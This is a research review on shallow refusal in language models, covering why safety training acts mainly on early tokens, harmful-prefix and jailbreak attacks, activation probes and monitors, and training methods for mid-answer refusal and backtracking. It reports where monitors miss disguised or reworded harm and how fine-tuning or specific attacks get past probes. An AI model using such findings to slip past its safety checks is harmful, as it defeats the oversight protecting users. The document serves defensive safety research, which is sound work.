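Suppose a model starts to comply with 1 in 1,000 plainly harmful requests and continues in 90 percent of those cases. Better training that cut the 90 percent to 10 would reduce harmful answers from 0.9 to 0.1 per 1,000 requests, a ninefold reduction in something already rare. If an attacker found a way to make the model start complying half the time, the same change in training would reduce harmful answers from 450 to 50 per 1,000.

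Refusal depth therefore matters most when someone is deliberately trying to get past the opening refusal, and it rarely affects users with ordinary questions. These experiments used only requests that were harmful from the beginning, so they don't cover harmless requests whose answers turn harmful partway, like the 160 in Li and colleagues' dataset.

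## Why refusal gathers at the beginning

Qi and colleagues trace the concentration of refusal in the first few tokens to the examples that models learn from. They point out that ordinary safety training doesn't specify how deep a refusal should reach, and developers don't intend it to work only at the beginning. A later explanation is that the learning process may favour the opening words even when every example is a complete refusal.

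### States the model never visits

People write the example refusals used in supervised fine-tuning, and they put the refusal at the start of the answer. Writing half a page of harmful instructions and then declining to continue would be odd, so the examples don't show the model how to stop partway through a harmful answer.

Reinforcement learning could in principle teach a model to recover from a harmful start, because the model trains on its own answers and is penalised for harmful ones. But a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful start. If it does so once in 10,000 answers, 100,000 practice answers to harmful requests contain about ten it could learn from.

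Comparisons between answers may have a similar bias. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, a different team (Qi, Qiu and colleagues) found that the signal distinguishing the preferred answer is often concentrated in its early tokens.

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, states the argument about self-written answers as a theorem. Let h(t) be the expected harm of the finished answer, given its first t tokens and the model's usual way of continuing. Training adjusts the model along a gradient, the direction and strength of the change that would most reduce harm. The part of the gradient that comes from token t equals the covariance between h(t) and the gradient of that token's log-probability. If every available token leads to the same expected harm, the covariance is zero and the model learns nothing at that position. Young uses the term "harm horizon" for the last position where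 the choice of token still affects the expected harm.

The two-token example from the previous section shows how the signal fades. Suppose that only "Yes, first" leads to harm, and that this harm has a value of 1. A model computes a raw score, called a logit, for each token and converts the logits into probabilities. The table shows how fast expected harm changes as the logit of "Yes" or "first" changes.

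| Choice | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" or "Sorry" | 0.90 × 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.086 | 0.02 × 0.98 × 0.92 = 0.018 |
| "first" or "but" | 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.043 | 0.02 × 0.92 × 0.08 = 0.0015 |

At the start of training, the signal at the first token is twice as strong as at the second. By the end it is twelve times as strong, mainly because the model now generates "Yes" so rarely that it gets little training on what follows.

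Young concludes that neither better optimisation nor more data would produce deep refusal, and that developers have to change the training objective so that it rewards recovery. This is close to the view of Qi and colleagues, who propose adding training examples in which the model recovers from a harmful start. Young presents the new objective as a theoretical basis for that kind of training.

The theorem predicts shallow training only if the first few tokens determine how harmful the answer will be. That is plausible if the score depends mainly on whether the answer refuses. If the score rises with each useful step of a procedure, later tokens still affect it, and the language model can learn from them in the rare answers that get that far. Young also cautions that the theorem describes which token positions training acts on, and that a base model might already behave safely, or harmfully,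 at later positions.

### Predictable tokens and small gradients

The lack of recovery examples doesn't explain why the model learns so little from complete refusals beyond their opening. Qi and colleagues quote a 325-token refusal from Llama-2-7B-Chat, and fine-tuning on such an answer would score the model's prediction of every token.

Lyu and colleagues attribute this to autoregressive consistency, a model's tendency to continue in the direction its text has already taken. Formally, a base model has this property on a set of answers if, for each answer and any small ε, there is a position after which the model gives each next token of the answer a probability above 1 − ε. So once the model is far enough into a refusal, it is almost certain to continue it, and the same holds for a harmful answer.

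Fine-tuning minimises the loss −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct next token. The gradient of this loss with respect to that token's logit has size 1 − p. In the last column below, the correct token's logit rises by 1 − p while the other logits stay fixed.

| Probability p | Gradient size 1 − p | Probability after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.21 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
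| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.9901 |

A base model rarely opens with a refusal when someone makes a harmful request, so the first refusal tokens have low probabilities and large gradients. Once those tokens are in place, the base model can already continue the refusal, so the remaining tokens have small gradients. Training therefore mostly changes the opening. The later tokens are still predictable after each update, so the next update leaves them mostly unchanged too. Lyu and colleagues prove by induction that this continues for a fixed number of updates if the updates are small enough and the model responds smoothly to them.

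Their theorem also covers DPO, which trains on harmful answers as well as refusals. A predictable harmful token also has a small gradient, so DPO does little to suppress it at first. But as DPO lowers that token's probability, 1 − p grows and the suppression gets stronger. With enough training, DPO could move outside the range the theorem covers. This may be why *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* found a clear drop in the probabilities of harmful tokens at positions 20 to 100.

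### Near-certainty and the measured probabilities

Lyu and colleagues checked the assumption on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using 256 harmful instructions that each came with a refusal and a harmful answer. The average probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, then levelled off at around 0.5, far below the near-certainty that the theorem assumes.

An average probability of 0.5 means an average gradient size of 0.5, fifty times the value at p = 0.99. Late tokens also far outnumber early ones. In a refusal of 325 tokens, the gradient sizes of five opening tokens at p = 0.1 would add up to 4.5, and those of the 320 later tokens at p = 0.5 would add up to 160. The comparison is crude because gradients pointing in different directions partly cancel, but it shows that late tokens need not be negligible.

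At the measured probabilities, the theorem guarantees nothing. It limits the contribution of each late token to C√(2ε)/(1 − ε), where C is the most the logits can respond to a change in the model's weights. This limit is 0.14C for ε = 0.01, but 2C for ε = 0.5, which is more than the 1.41C that any token could contribute under the same assumption about C.

Lyu and colleagues accept that their measurements support only a "soft" version of the assumption. They argue that 0.5 is already high for ordinary prose, where the same thought can be put in many ways. A model may be certain to go on refusing while its probability for the next words is split between "help with" and "assist with". If so, the late gradients would mostly train it towards one wording and do little to make it refuse. This weaker argument is plausible and fits the previous section's finding that many of the tokens affected by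 training had nothing to do with harm, but the theorem does not prove it.

Young reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. All positions share the same weights, so training that targets the opening also shifts the probabilities later in the answer, but in ways unrelated to harm. On this account, the divergence between a trained model and its base model should stay above zero at late positions without helping the model to recover. As predicted, the divergence for Llama 3.1 8B in *Rethinking Deep Alignment* stays above zero, falling from about 1.8 to about 0.5. To confirm the account, researchers would also have to show that the trained model recovers no better than its base model from those late positions.

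Qi and colleagues measured gradients while undoing the safety training of Llama-2-7B-Chat by fine-tuning it on 100 harmful examples. The loss and gradients were much larger at the first few tokens than at later ones. Six updates raised the share of harmful answers from 1.5 to 87.9 percent. The larger early gradients support the idea that unexpected opening tokens dominate learning, but models may not acquire safety training in the same way they lose it.

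*Rethinking Deep Alignment* offers a rival explanation, that the training signal is weaker at later positions. Early tokens influence every later prediction, while later tokens depend on long contexts that dilute their gradients. One result from Ma and colleagues counts against position as the main cause. Their models assess the request before writing down a decision, and the divergence was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision and faded afterwards. The effect of training had moved with the decision, as expected under both Young's explanation and that of Lyu and colleagues.

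### Why depth is an incomplete description

Lyu and colleagues also found that a model can turn harmful after a long refusal. Refusal depth doesn't capture this because it concerns only harmful text at the start of an answer. If the underlying problem is that models continue whatever they most recently began, harmful text that starts at token 200 could have the same effect as harmful text at token 1, even in a model that recovers well from harmful starts. A fuller description would give the chance that a model returns to refusing from any partial answer, wherever the harmful text begins. Training examples that all begin with harmful text may also not teach a model to recover when the harmful text comes later.

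### Models that do not write from left to right

Most language models write the first word of an answer first, so it is hard to tell whether refusal is concentrated at the beginning of the text or at the beginning of the writing process. Diffusion language models separate the two. Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues (2026), in *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model*, describe the simplest kind, which starts with a row of blank positions called masks. At each denoising step, the model predicts a token for every blank and keeps a few of them, repeating this until no blanks remain. It can therefore settle a word in the middle of the answer before the opening word.

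Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *A2D*, compared two trained versions of LLaDA, an open diffusion model, with their base model on 150 harmful prompts. Divergence from the base model was high in the earliest steps and then dropped quickly, whether the model filled in the answer from left to right, in order of confidence or in random order. Random order scatters the earliest tokens across the whole answer, so the effect can't come only from the start of the text.

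In the most detailed study, *Beyond Token Positions* (September 2026), Wang, Shi and colleagues examined two open diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream. They tracked two words typical of refusals and found that these most often became the model's top prediction within the first 8 percent of steps and the first 2 to 8 percent of positions.

To separate the two, Wang and colleagues fixed a short phrase at different positions in the blank answer before the first step. They gave the base models a refusal phrase and the safety-trained models a compliant one. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers to one set of harmful prompts.

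| Model and phrase | No phrase | At the front | Halfway | Three quarters in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA base, refusal | 86.3 | 7.7 | 35.5 | 41.9 |
| Dream base, refusal | 66.5 | 10.9 | 48.6 | 60.4 |
| LLaDA trained, compliance | 1.3 | 93.9 | 38.3 | 29.7 |
| Dream trained, compliance | 1.9 | 74.1 | 5.1 | 5.1 |

The phrase had by far the largest effect at the front of the answer, so the step cannot be the only thing that matters. Three quarters of the way through the answer, the phrase still had a large effect in LLaDA, but in Dream it changed the result by only 3 to 6 percentage points. Wang and colleagues conclude that early steps matter wherever the token appears, but the evidence is much stronger for LLaDA than for Dream.

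They also varied the step at which they fixed a refusal word in place. Fixing it in the first few steps made the base models safer, but fixing it after about step 8 had little effect. However, they fixed a refusal word only when it was the model's top prediction at the chosen step, so the late attempts may look weak partly because fewer of them took place. Li, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *DiffuGuard*, avoided this problem by always forcing a refusal word into the first position of LLaDA's answer. They too found that the word helped more the earlier they inserted it. Part of the reason may be that a word fixed late has less unwritten text left to influence.

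By contrast, Xie, Song and Luo (2025), in *Where to Start Alignment?*, found that phrases fixed in the middle of LLaDA's answers led to more harm than phrases fixed at the front, where the model often began to comply and then went back to refusing. But they used different kinds of phrase in the two positions, so the wording may explain the difference. Wang and colleagues used the same phrase in every position, which makes their comparison more reliable.

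Xie and colleagues also found that LLaDA fills in its answers almost from left to right, for both harmless and harmful prompts. So in normal use, the positions it fills first are mostly those at the start of the answer, even though it could fill them in a different order.

Both explanations for shallow refusal apply to diffusion models too. Their training data presumably also lack answers that begin harmfully and then recover, and the last few blanks in a nearly complete refusal are easy to predict. The front position may have such a strong effect because the refusals these models learned from usually open with an apology.

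LLaDA and Dream, as tested here, never change a token once they have filled it in, but some other diffusion models can. Some turn a few finished tokens back into masks and predict them again, and *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses this to correct harmful text in the partial answer. Google's Gemma Diffusion starts from random tokens instead of masks and can change any of them as it goes. It works in blocks of 256 tokens, according to Kuleshov and colleagues, so in the bread recipe it could still replace the "12" at token 130 until it had finished the first block. Early tokens may constrain these models less, so the results for LLaDA and Dream may not apply to them.

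Wang and colleagues also found that in 98 percent of LLaDA's harmful answers and 96 percent of Dream's, a refusal word was the top prediction for at least one of the first 16 positions at some step, though the models rarely kept it. In LLaDA, the refusal signal lasted an average of 7.4 steps before a harmful answer and 21.3 before a safe one. Dream showed a similar gap.

The researchers tested this by making the model keep a refusal word if the signal was strong enough for three steps in a row. This lowered the share of harmful answers in 11 of 12 comparisons, but in the hardest test for LLaDA the share fell only from 40.5 to 34.0 percent. Losing an early refusal signal therefore seems to explain some of the harmful answers, but not all.

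## Whether a model recognises harm it does not stop

LLaDA and Dream often came close to refusing but then wrote a harmful answer. Other language models may also contain some internal sign that their text is harmful and still continue writing it. Researchers look for such signs in a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally at each token. They usually use a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input instead of text.

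If a probe can separate harmful answers from harmless ones, the operator can use it to stop an answer that the model would have finished. It is less clear whether the model "recognises" the harm in any stronger sense.

### Making the model judge its own text

The simplest approach is a self-check prompt. The software pauses the answer, asks the model whether the text so far is harmful, and ends the answer if the reply is yes. Zhang and colleagues note that models often label the text harmful even when they would otherwise have continued it.

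Their own method, Any-Depth Alignment, works without a question. Partway through an answer, it reinserts the assistant header, a short fixed sequence of tokens that marks the start of the model's turn. In ordinary safety training, refusals come right after this header, so repeating it may set off a refusal mid-answer too.

In the first version, the software copies the partial answer at regular intervals, for example every 100 tokens. It adds the header to the copy and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If these contain a refusal, the software shows the refusal to the user and ends the answer. Otherwise it discards the copy, and the model continues the original. With these settings, the checks increase the number of tokens the model writes by at most a fifth.

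The second version inserts the header but generates no text. A linear probe reads the activations h at one header token, in one of the model's middle layers, and computes

p(harmful) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where training sets the weights w and the constant b. If the probe classifies the text as harmful, the software ends the answer.

To train the probe, Zhang and colleagues took 22,000 harmless answers from two public collections and 11,000 harmful ones from their fully compliant GPT model. They cut each answer to 500 tokens and inserted the header every 25 tokens, which gave about 600,000 examples for training and 60,000 for validation. The probes classified more than 99.5 percent of the validation examples correctly across the model families tested.

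That accuracy may partly reflect the writing style of the GPT model, since it wrote all the harmful examples. It also wrote the harmful starts in the main test, so those results could be too favourable for the same reason.

### Results after a harmful start

The table shows results for Gemma-2-9B. The second column gives the lowest and highest shares of answers refused or stopped after a 500-token harmful start, across four sets of requests. The other columns give false refusal rates, first the highest on seven ordinary benchmarks (such as mathematics and general knowledge), then the rate on XSTest, a set of harmless requests containing alarming words.

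| Method | Refused or stopped | Ordinary benchmarks | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated model | 0–1.3% | 1.5% | 14.0% |
| Model trained to refuse partway | 47–61% | 2.0% | 12.8% |
| Self-check prompt | 95–99% | 3.4% | 20.6% |
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | 91–95% | 13.2% | 1.3% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 (IBM) | 96–99.6% | 3.1% | 8.6% |
| Header and short continuation | 79–94% | 0.6% | 6.2% |
| Header and probe | 99.7–100% | 1.8% | 0.4% |

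The false refusal rates for the checks and the external guards include only the flags they raise themselves, so some are lower than the untreated model's 14.0 percent.

The probe version stayed near 100 percent on all the open models tested, with harmful starts of up to 2,500 tokens. The continuation version did well on models with thorough safety training and worse on others, such as a small model from DeepSeek. The probe still worked on that model because the model's activations separated harmful text from harmless text, but the model often failed to refuse even after a new header.

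Anthropic's interface doesn't expose activations, so Zhang and colleagues could test only an approximation of the continuation version on Claude Sonnet 4. This approximation restored the refusal rate to at least 90 percent at every depth.

They also tested jailbreaks, in which the model writes the harmful text itself, so the GPT model's style is a less likely explanation for the probe's success. The software ran a check every 25 tokens. The next table gives the share of attempts in which no check flagged the output, averaged over four kinds of attack on 50 AdvBench requests.

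| Model | No check | Self-check | Continuation | Probe | Granite Guardian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72% | 0.5% | 7.5% | 2% | 0.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 76.5% | 0.5% | 19.5% | 2% | 0.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95% | 62.5% | 31.5% | 5% | 0% |
| Ministral-8B | 98% | 35% | 60% | 2% | 0% |

Self-checks worked almost perfectly on two models and poorly on the other two. Zhang and colleagues also found them ineffective on reasoning models, which need to write at length before giving a good verdict. Granite Guardian, which reads only the text, missed fewer attacks than the probe on all four models, so the probe's main advantage over the best external guard is that it takes less compute.

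A probe check takes about 25 milliseconds however long the answer is, because the model has already processed the preceding text. An external guard of similar size that rereads everything takes nearly 500 milliseconds for a 10,000-token answer. But the external classifiers that Kavumba and colleagues timed were faster than the probe check.

The probe also kept working after further fine-tuning had removed most of the model's ability to refuse partway through an answer. After 1,000 steps of training on harmless instructions, the probe still stopped over 99 percent of answers that began with 100 tokens of harmful text. It did less well against some jailbreaks. After 200 steps of the same training on Gemma-2-9B, one attack got past the probe in 42 percent of attempts, and in 28 percent when the software switched off the fine-tuned weights during the check.

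### A repeat test on newer models

Yang and colleagues tested both versions in November 2026 to compare them with their own method. The table shows the percentage of answers that were still harmful after a 500-token start, and false refusals on XSTest. Without a defence, 83 to 94 percent of answers were harmful.

| Model | Harmful, continuation | Harmful, probe | False refusals, no check | False refusals, continuation | False refusals, probe |
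|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3–15% | 0–0.3% | 8% | 41% | 8% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.3–3% | 7–9% | 12% | 38% | 60% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0% | 1–5% | 6% | 48% | 41% |

On the newer models, the method still stopped harmful answers well, but its rate of false refusals was no longer low. Yang and colleagues include the model's own refusals in their totals, which explains only a small part of the difference. Zhang and colleagues had chosen a layer and a header token for each of their models, and the settings for the newer models may have been less suitable. Unsuitable settings can't explain the false refusals of the continuation version, because it has no probe. An operator would need to measure false refusals again for each new model.

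### Why the header gives a clearer signal

Zhang and colleagues also trained probes on the last token the model had written, but these were consistently less accurate than probes on the header. As answers grew longer, harmful and harmless ones became easier to separate at the header but harder at the last written token.

They attribute this to training. Refusals follow the header, so the model learns to use the header tokens to gather the information that determines whether it refuses or answers. The last written token mainly helps predict the next word, and its activations also vary with the word itself. The header is always the same, so any differences in its activations must come from the text before it. But a fixed token isn't enough by itself, because inserting a line break worked less well than inserting any of the header tokens.

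*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports that the activations of four models varied along only about 8 to 15 effective dimensions at the token where the text switches from request to answer. At ordinary words, the number was more than 33 in the three models with reported figures. Less unrelated variation should make it easier for a simple probe to draw a boundary. These measurements come from the start of the answer, so they support the explanation only if a header inserted later behaves the same way.

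The header may have less of an advantage over probes that combine many tokens. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compared two probe designs on requests about biological weapons. One appended a fixed question about harm and read the activations at its end. The other scored every token and took the highest value of a running average that gave each new token a weight of one half. The two performed about equally well. Zhang and colleagues read a single written token, which may have been too noisy.

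### Signals in the written tokens

Inserting a header makes the model do computation it would not otherwise have done at that point. Any-Depth Alignment therefore shows that a model can produce a readable judgement when prompted, but not that the judgement already existed while the model was writing. Probes on the written tokens test for an existing judgement more directly.

In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) averaged activations over the first 32 tokens of answers from Llama-3.1-8B. They subtracted the average for harmless answers from the average for harmful ones to get a "harmfulness direction", then measured how far jailbroken answers pointed along it. Some attacks reworded the request so well that the model's activations showed no sign of harm while it read the request. The sign appeared once the model was writing the answer, but the model continued anyway. The sign was weaker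 when the attack disguised the request as computer code. For each type of attack, they plotted the token with the strongest reading, so a monitor that had to choose a token in advance might get a weaker one.

Yang and colleagues tracked signals of refusal and harmfulness through the harmful opening of an answer, using a method that translates activations into words such as "sorry" or "illegal". Both signals faded as the opening grew longer. By its end, the refusal signal had fallen to its level in harmless text, while the harmfulness signal remained above that level. Chua and colleagues found a strong refusal signal during many jailbroken answers. However, the two studies measured refusal differently, and the models had written the harmful text themselves only in Chua and colleagues' study.

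*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, 2026) also reported success with a probe on the first tokens the model wrote. Mitra withdrew support for the experimental results in November 2026 after finding errors in the evaluation code.

Yang and colleagues then changed the activations to test whether the lost refusal signal mattered. Whenever the signal fell below a target set before the answer began, they pushed it back up. In the one set of requests reported here, at most 2.5 percent of answers after 500-token starts were harmful on three models, and 11.5 percent were harmful on a fourth, Qwen3-8B. Pushing in random directions left 53 to 81 percent harmful on three of the four models, but it worked almost as well on Gemma 4, so the result for that model is weak evidence about refusal in particular.

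The target depended partly on how strongly the model had registered the request as harmful. When Yang and colleagues left out this harm signal for Qwen3.5-4B, harmful answers rose from 0–1 percent to 9–24 percent. The signal therefore contained information that could restore refusals, even though the model had not used it to stop on its own.

### From "a probe can read it" to "the model knows it"

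A probe can score well without detecting what it was designed to detect. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) examined a probe meant to judge whether a situation broke a particular rule. Its AUROC was 0.952, meaning it ranked a random violation above a random non-violation about 95 percent of the time. The researchers then corrupted the rule, retrained the probe, and found that its performance barely depended on the rule. The probe had learned to detect situations that sounded like violations in general.

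A header probe could similarly be reading the model's plan to refuse, with no separate judgement of harm behind it. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested this on requests, using 15 models and 38 ways of reading their activations. They looked at requests that one model refused and another answered. For models A and B, let π(A) be the chance that A's probe scores a request that A refused above one that A answered, and define π(B) in the same way. Their measure is

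Π = π(A) + π(B) − 1

If both probes measure only how harmful a request looks, they rank the requests identically. B's probe then gets wrong every pair that A's gets right, so Π is zero. If each probe follows its own model's decision, Π is positive.

For one probe design, Π was 0.04 at the end of the user's message and 0.23 at the last header token before the answer. It was 0.45 for the model's own probability of opening with a refusal. The probe's reading at the header token therefore partly followed the model's decision about whether to refuse, including its mistakes. For example, Qwen3-8B at first declined a harmless request for a plan to "assassinate procrastination", and the probe also flagged the request at the header token.

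On reworded requests, the same design caught 44 percent of harmful ones at the header, while the models' refusals caught 32 percent at the same rate of false alarms. Much of this gain came from refusals that a keyword search had missed. At the end of the user's message, the design caught only 23 percent. Other probes at that position matched classifiers that see only the text, though a probe trained on 2,000 examples per class handled persuasive wording better.

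Mishra and colleagues also found that header probes trained on many examples labelled for harm followed the model's decision less closely, but caught no more harm than the model's refusals did. The probe in Any-Depth Alignment was trained on far more such examples, and on the DeepSeek model it flagged text that the model didn't refuse, so it probably doesn't just copy the model's decision. It may instead be a good text classifier that happens to use the model's activations as input.

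Experiments that alter the model give better evidence that recognising harm is separate from refusing or producing it. Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that pushing activations along a harmfulness direction made models treat harmless instructions as harmful. Pushing them along a refusal direction produced refusals without changing whether the models treated the instructions as harmful. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that models wrote much less harmful text after weights involved in writing it were removed, but could still largely detect and explain harm.

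These results support the claim that recognising harm and producing it are partly separate inside a model, but they don't show that every accurate probe detects the model's own judgement of harm.

### Subtle and disguised harm

The harmful starts in the main tests answer openly harmful requests, often in great detail, so their harm is easy to recognise. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, studied harder cases by writing 647 harmful requests in indirect, direct and blunt forms. Google's Gemma 4 31B answered 12 of the blunt versions and 340 of the indirect ones at least once in eight attempts. For 86 percent of the requests that it answered only in a softer form, two graders both judged at least one answer harmful.

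The model's internal harm signal weakened as the wording of requests softened. Three monitors that read the model's activations caught 66 to 71 percent of the indirect requests it refused, but only 21 to 24 percent of those it answered. Text classifiers also caught a smaller share of the answered requests, although the best of them caught 55 percent. Combining monitors barely helped, because they tended to miss the same requests.

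Checks that run while a model is writing its answer also catch less when the harmful request is disguised. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* (2026) describes one such check, which blocked 92 to 100 percent of attempts with three kinds of attack on five models. It blocked 61 to 99 percent of attempts with a fourth attack, which disguises the harmful request. It also wrongly refused 5 to 18 percent of harmless requests.

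Karne tested monitors only on requests, and an answer can be much more explicit than the request. A probe that reads the answer might therefore catch some of the harm those monitors missed, as happened with the reworded requests in the study by Chua and colleagues. It would help less when the answer is also indirect or written in code.

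## Training a model to stop or start over

Any-Depth Alignment leaves the model unchanged and relies on outside software to end a harmful answer. Researchers have also trained models to react to their own harmful text, using three methods that differ in what happens to the words already written.

Suppose the model in the bread example has just written "12 kilograms". If it has learned to refuse partway, it declines to continue, and the wrong figure stays above the refusal. If it has learned to restart, it discards the whole recipe and begins another. If it has learned local removal, it deletes the last few tokens, writes "1.2 kilograms" and carries on.

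### Refusing partway

Qi and colleagues made the recovery examples that ordinary safety data lack. Each example consists of a harmful request x, the first k tokens of a harmful answer h, and a refusal r that follows abruptly, often in mid-sentence. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat to minimise the average of

−0.2 × ln p(r | x, h₁, …, hₖ) − 0.8 × ln p(y | z)

where z is a harmless instruction and y is the answer the model gave to it before this training. The second term keeps the model's ordinary behaviour from drifting. In half the cases k was zero, which makes a normal refusal, and in the rest it was a random number from 1 to 100. The harmful tokens serve only as context, so the model doesn't learn to write them.

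In the earlier two-token example, this training would supply the "Yes" that the model rarely writes itself. The model gives "but" a probability of 0.08, so the gradient at that token has size 0.92, about as large as the gradient for "Sorry" at the start of safety training.

Training on only 256 such examples reduced harmful answers from 42.1 to 2.8 percent after a 5-token start and from 57.0 to 4.5 percent after a 40-token start. Harmful answers fell less, from 36.5 to 18.4 percent, against a jailbreak that automatically searches for text to add to the request. The model became slightly less useful in general, with its win rate against an older OpenAI model falling from 51.8 to 49.5 percent.

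The protection seems to extend about as far into an answer as the starts used in training. Lyu and colleagues repeated the method using only 50-token starts. Their Llama-2 model gave harmful answers in 3.8 percent of cases after 25 harmful tokens, 9.0 percent after 50 and 20.9 percent after 100.

In this method each example shows the model a single turn from harm to refusal. Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, also use harmful starts of random length, but add a second loss that teaches the turn at every position. For a harmful answer of n tokens, it is

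−[ ln p(sorry | x) + ln p(sorry | x, h₁) + … + ln p(sorry | x, h₁, …, hₙ₋₁) ]

A 400-token answer thus has 400 places where "sorry" is the correct next token. The researchers trained Llama-3-70B on 3,000 harmful requests and 60,000 ordinary ones, tested it against six kinds of jailbreak and judged the answers by hand. The table shows the percentage of jailbreak attempts that succeeded.

| Training | Four attacks through the prompt alone | Two attacks that need access to the model |
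|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 63.6 | 84.5 |
| With harmful starts | 55.8 | 30.5 |
| With "sorry" at every position | 17.6 | 8.5 |
| With both | 11.8 | 3.0 |

Training on harmful starts alone did not reduce the success of an attack that disguises the request as computer code. The attack succeeded in 88 percent of attempts, compared with 86 percent after ordinary training and 21.5 percent after training with both losses. In this attack the harm becomes apparent only as the model fills in the code, so a model that can refuse only at the beginning has little evidence that it should.

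The training moved refusals deeper into the answer. When Yuan and colleagues tested the ordinary Llama-3-8B chat model, 478 of its 480 refusals began within the first five tokens. After they trained the 70B model with the second loss, 22.3 percent of its safe answers had a refusal word beyond the thirtieth token. They also recounted the results, treating any answer with at least one harmful step as a failure, and the success rates barely changed. The model had almost always refused before the first harmful step, which matters because a refusal partway through an answer leaves the earlier text in place.

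The drawback is that false refusals rose from 18.8 to 64.0 percent on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound alarming. Adding 200 XSTest examples to the training data brought the rate down to 18.0 percent but raised the average success rate of the attacks from 8.8 to 13.2 percent. The 18.0 percent was measured on the rest of XSTest, so the rate could be higher for other kinds of borderline requests. Some increase in false refusals is to be expected, because a model that can refuse at any token has more chances to refuse wrongly. If each token carried an independent 0.1 percent chance of a false refusal, 33 percent of harmless 400-token answers would break off (1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰).

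### Rewarding earlier corrections

Neither training method teaches the model that an early refusal is better than a late one. *Course-Correction* (Xu, Cai and colleagues, 2024) adds that preference to the training data by ranking six answers to each of 50,000 harmful requests. A fully safe answer ranks first, followed by answers that turn back after about one, two, three and four fifths of a harmful answer, with the complete harmful answer last.

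Six answers make 15 pairs for DPO. In five of these, the fully safe answer is preferred to one that starts harmfully. In four, a corrected answer is preferred to the complete harmful one, and in the other six, an earlier correction is preferred to a later one. DPO compares the log-probabilities of whole answers, so any opening that two answers share cancels out. Training can therefore favor a corrected answer over the complete harmful one without making their shared harmful opening more likely.

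After this training, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2-7B corrected themselves more often, and four kinds of jailbreak succeeded less often. Scores on general benchmarks fell by less than 1 percent.

Xu and colleagues also measured how often ten existing models corrected themselves within 32 tokens after a harmful start of 10 to 80 tokens. The averages ranged from 10 percent for the smallest Qwen2 model to 96 percent for Llama-3-8B. Qwen2-7B averaged 85 percent and the ten times larger Qwen2-72B only 18 percent, so size alone does not seem to deepen refusal. The 96 percent is also far better than the *J-Anchor* results for the closely related Llama-3.1-8B. Measured depth evidently depends a good deal on the requests, the starts and the definition of a correction.

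### Training on the worst continuation

All these examples put the harmful text first. Lyu and colleagues found that a model trained this way recovers less well when the harmful text comes later. After 25 harmful tokens in the middle of a refusal, it gave harmful answers in 18.4 percent of cases, compared with 3.8 percent when the same amount of harmful text came at the start.

They propose training on the partial answers from which the current model is least likely to recover. For each refusal in the training data, they prepare 32 versions in which a harmful passage interrupts it at different points, and score each version by

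Φ = (average log-probability per token of continuing the harm) − (the same average for the likeliest of four short refusals)

The version with the highest Φ becomes the training example, and the model learns to return to the refusal from there. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat after three kinds of training.

| Harmful text supplied in the test | Ordinary refusals | Harmful starts | Worst case |
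|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens, at the start | 75.3 | 3.8 | 6.5 |
| 100 tokens, at the start | 84.3 | 20.9 | 21.2 |
| 25 tokens, later | 76.6 | 18.4 | 2.7 |
| 100 tokens, later | 85.8 | 34.3 | 5.9 |

Worst-case training clearly helps when the harm is in the middle of an answer, although the test passages resemble those in the training data. When the harm was at the start, it did not improve Llama-2's results, and on Gemma-2-9B it did worse than training on harmful starts (13.8 against 7.1 percent after 25 tokens). Lyu and colleagues present it as a first attempt at a defence. A training set would probably need both worst-case examples and harmful starts.

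Xie and colleagues, in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, make the training harder in a different way. They use harmful starts of 20 to 25 tokens and, at randomly chosen layers and tokens, remove the part of the model's activations associated with refusal. The model then has to refuse despite a weakened internal signal, roughly the condition that *J-Anchor* found after long harmful openings. They report about 95 percent fewer successful attacks across four model families and six kinds of attack.

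### Discarding the answer and restarting

A model that refuses partway through an answer cannot withdraw what it has already written. *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024, a different team from the one behind Any-Depth Alignment) adds a reset token to the model's vocabulary. If the model starts a harmful answer, it can write the reset token and then a new answer. Once the new answer is complete, the server deletes everything up to and including the reset token and sends the rest.

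A reset removes the deleted text from the answer the user receives but leaves it in the model's context. The researchers suggest that having it there may help the model write a safer answer.

Training has two stages. The supervised stage uses requests that each have a safe answer y⁺ and an unsafe one y⁻. The researchers cut the unsafe answer at random points until a safety classifier, Meta's Llama Guard 2, judges the piece unsafe. This gives the model some actual harm to react to without making it write the whole answer first. The loss for each example is

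−ln p(reset, y⁺ | x, start of y⁻) − ln p(y⁺ | x)

The first term trains the model to reset after an unsafe start and then answer safely, and the second trains it to answer safely from the beginning. Neither term includes the probability of the unsafe start, because including it would reward the model for writing harmful openings.

The second stage uses DPO with two kinds of pair.

| Preferred | Rejected | What the pair encourages |
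|---|---|---|
| Unsafe start, reset, safe answer | Complete unsafe answer | Resetting when the text is unsafe |
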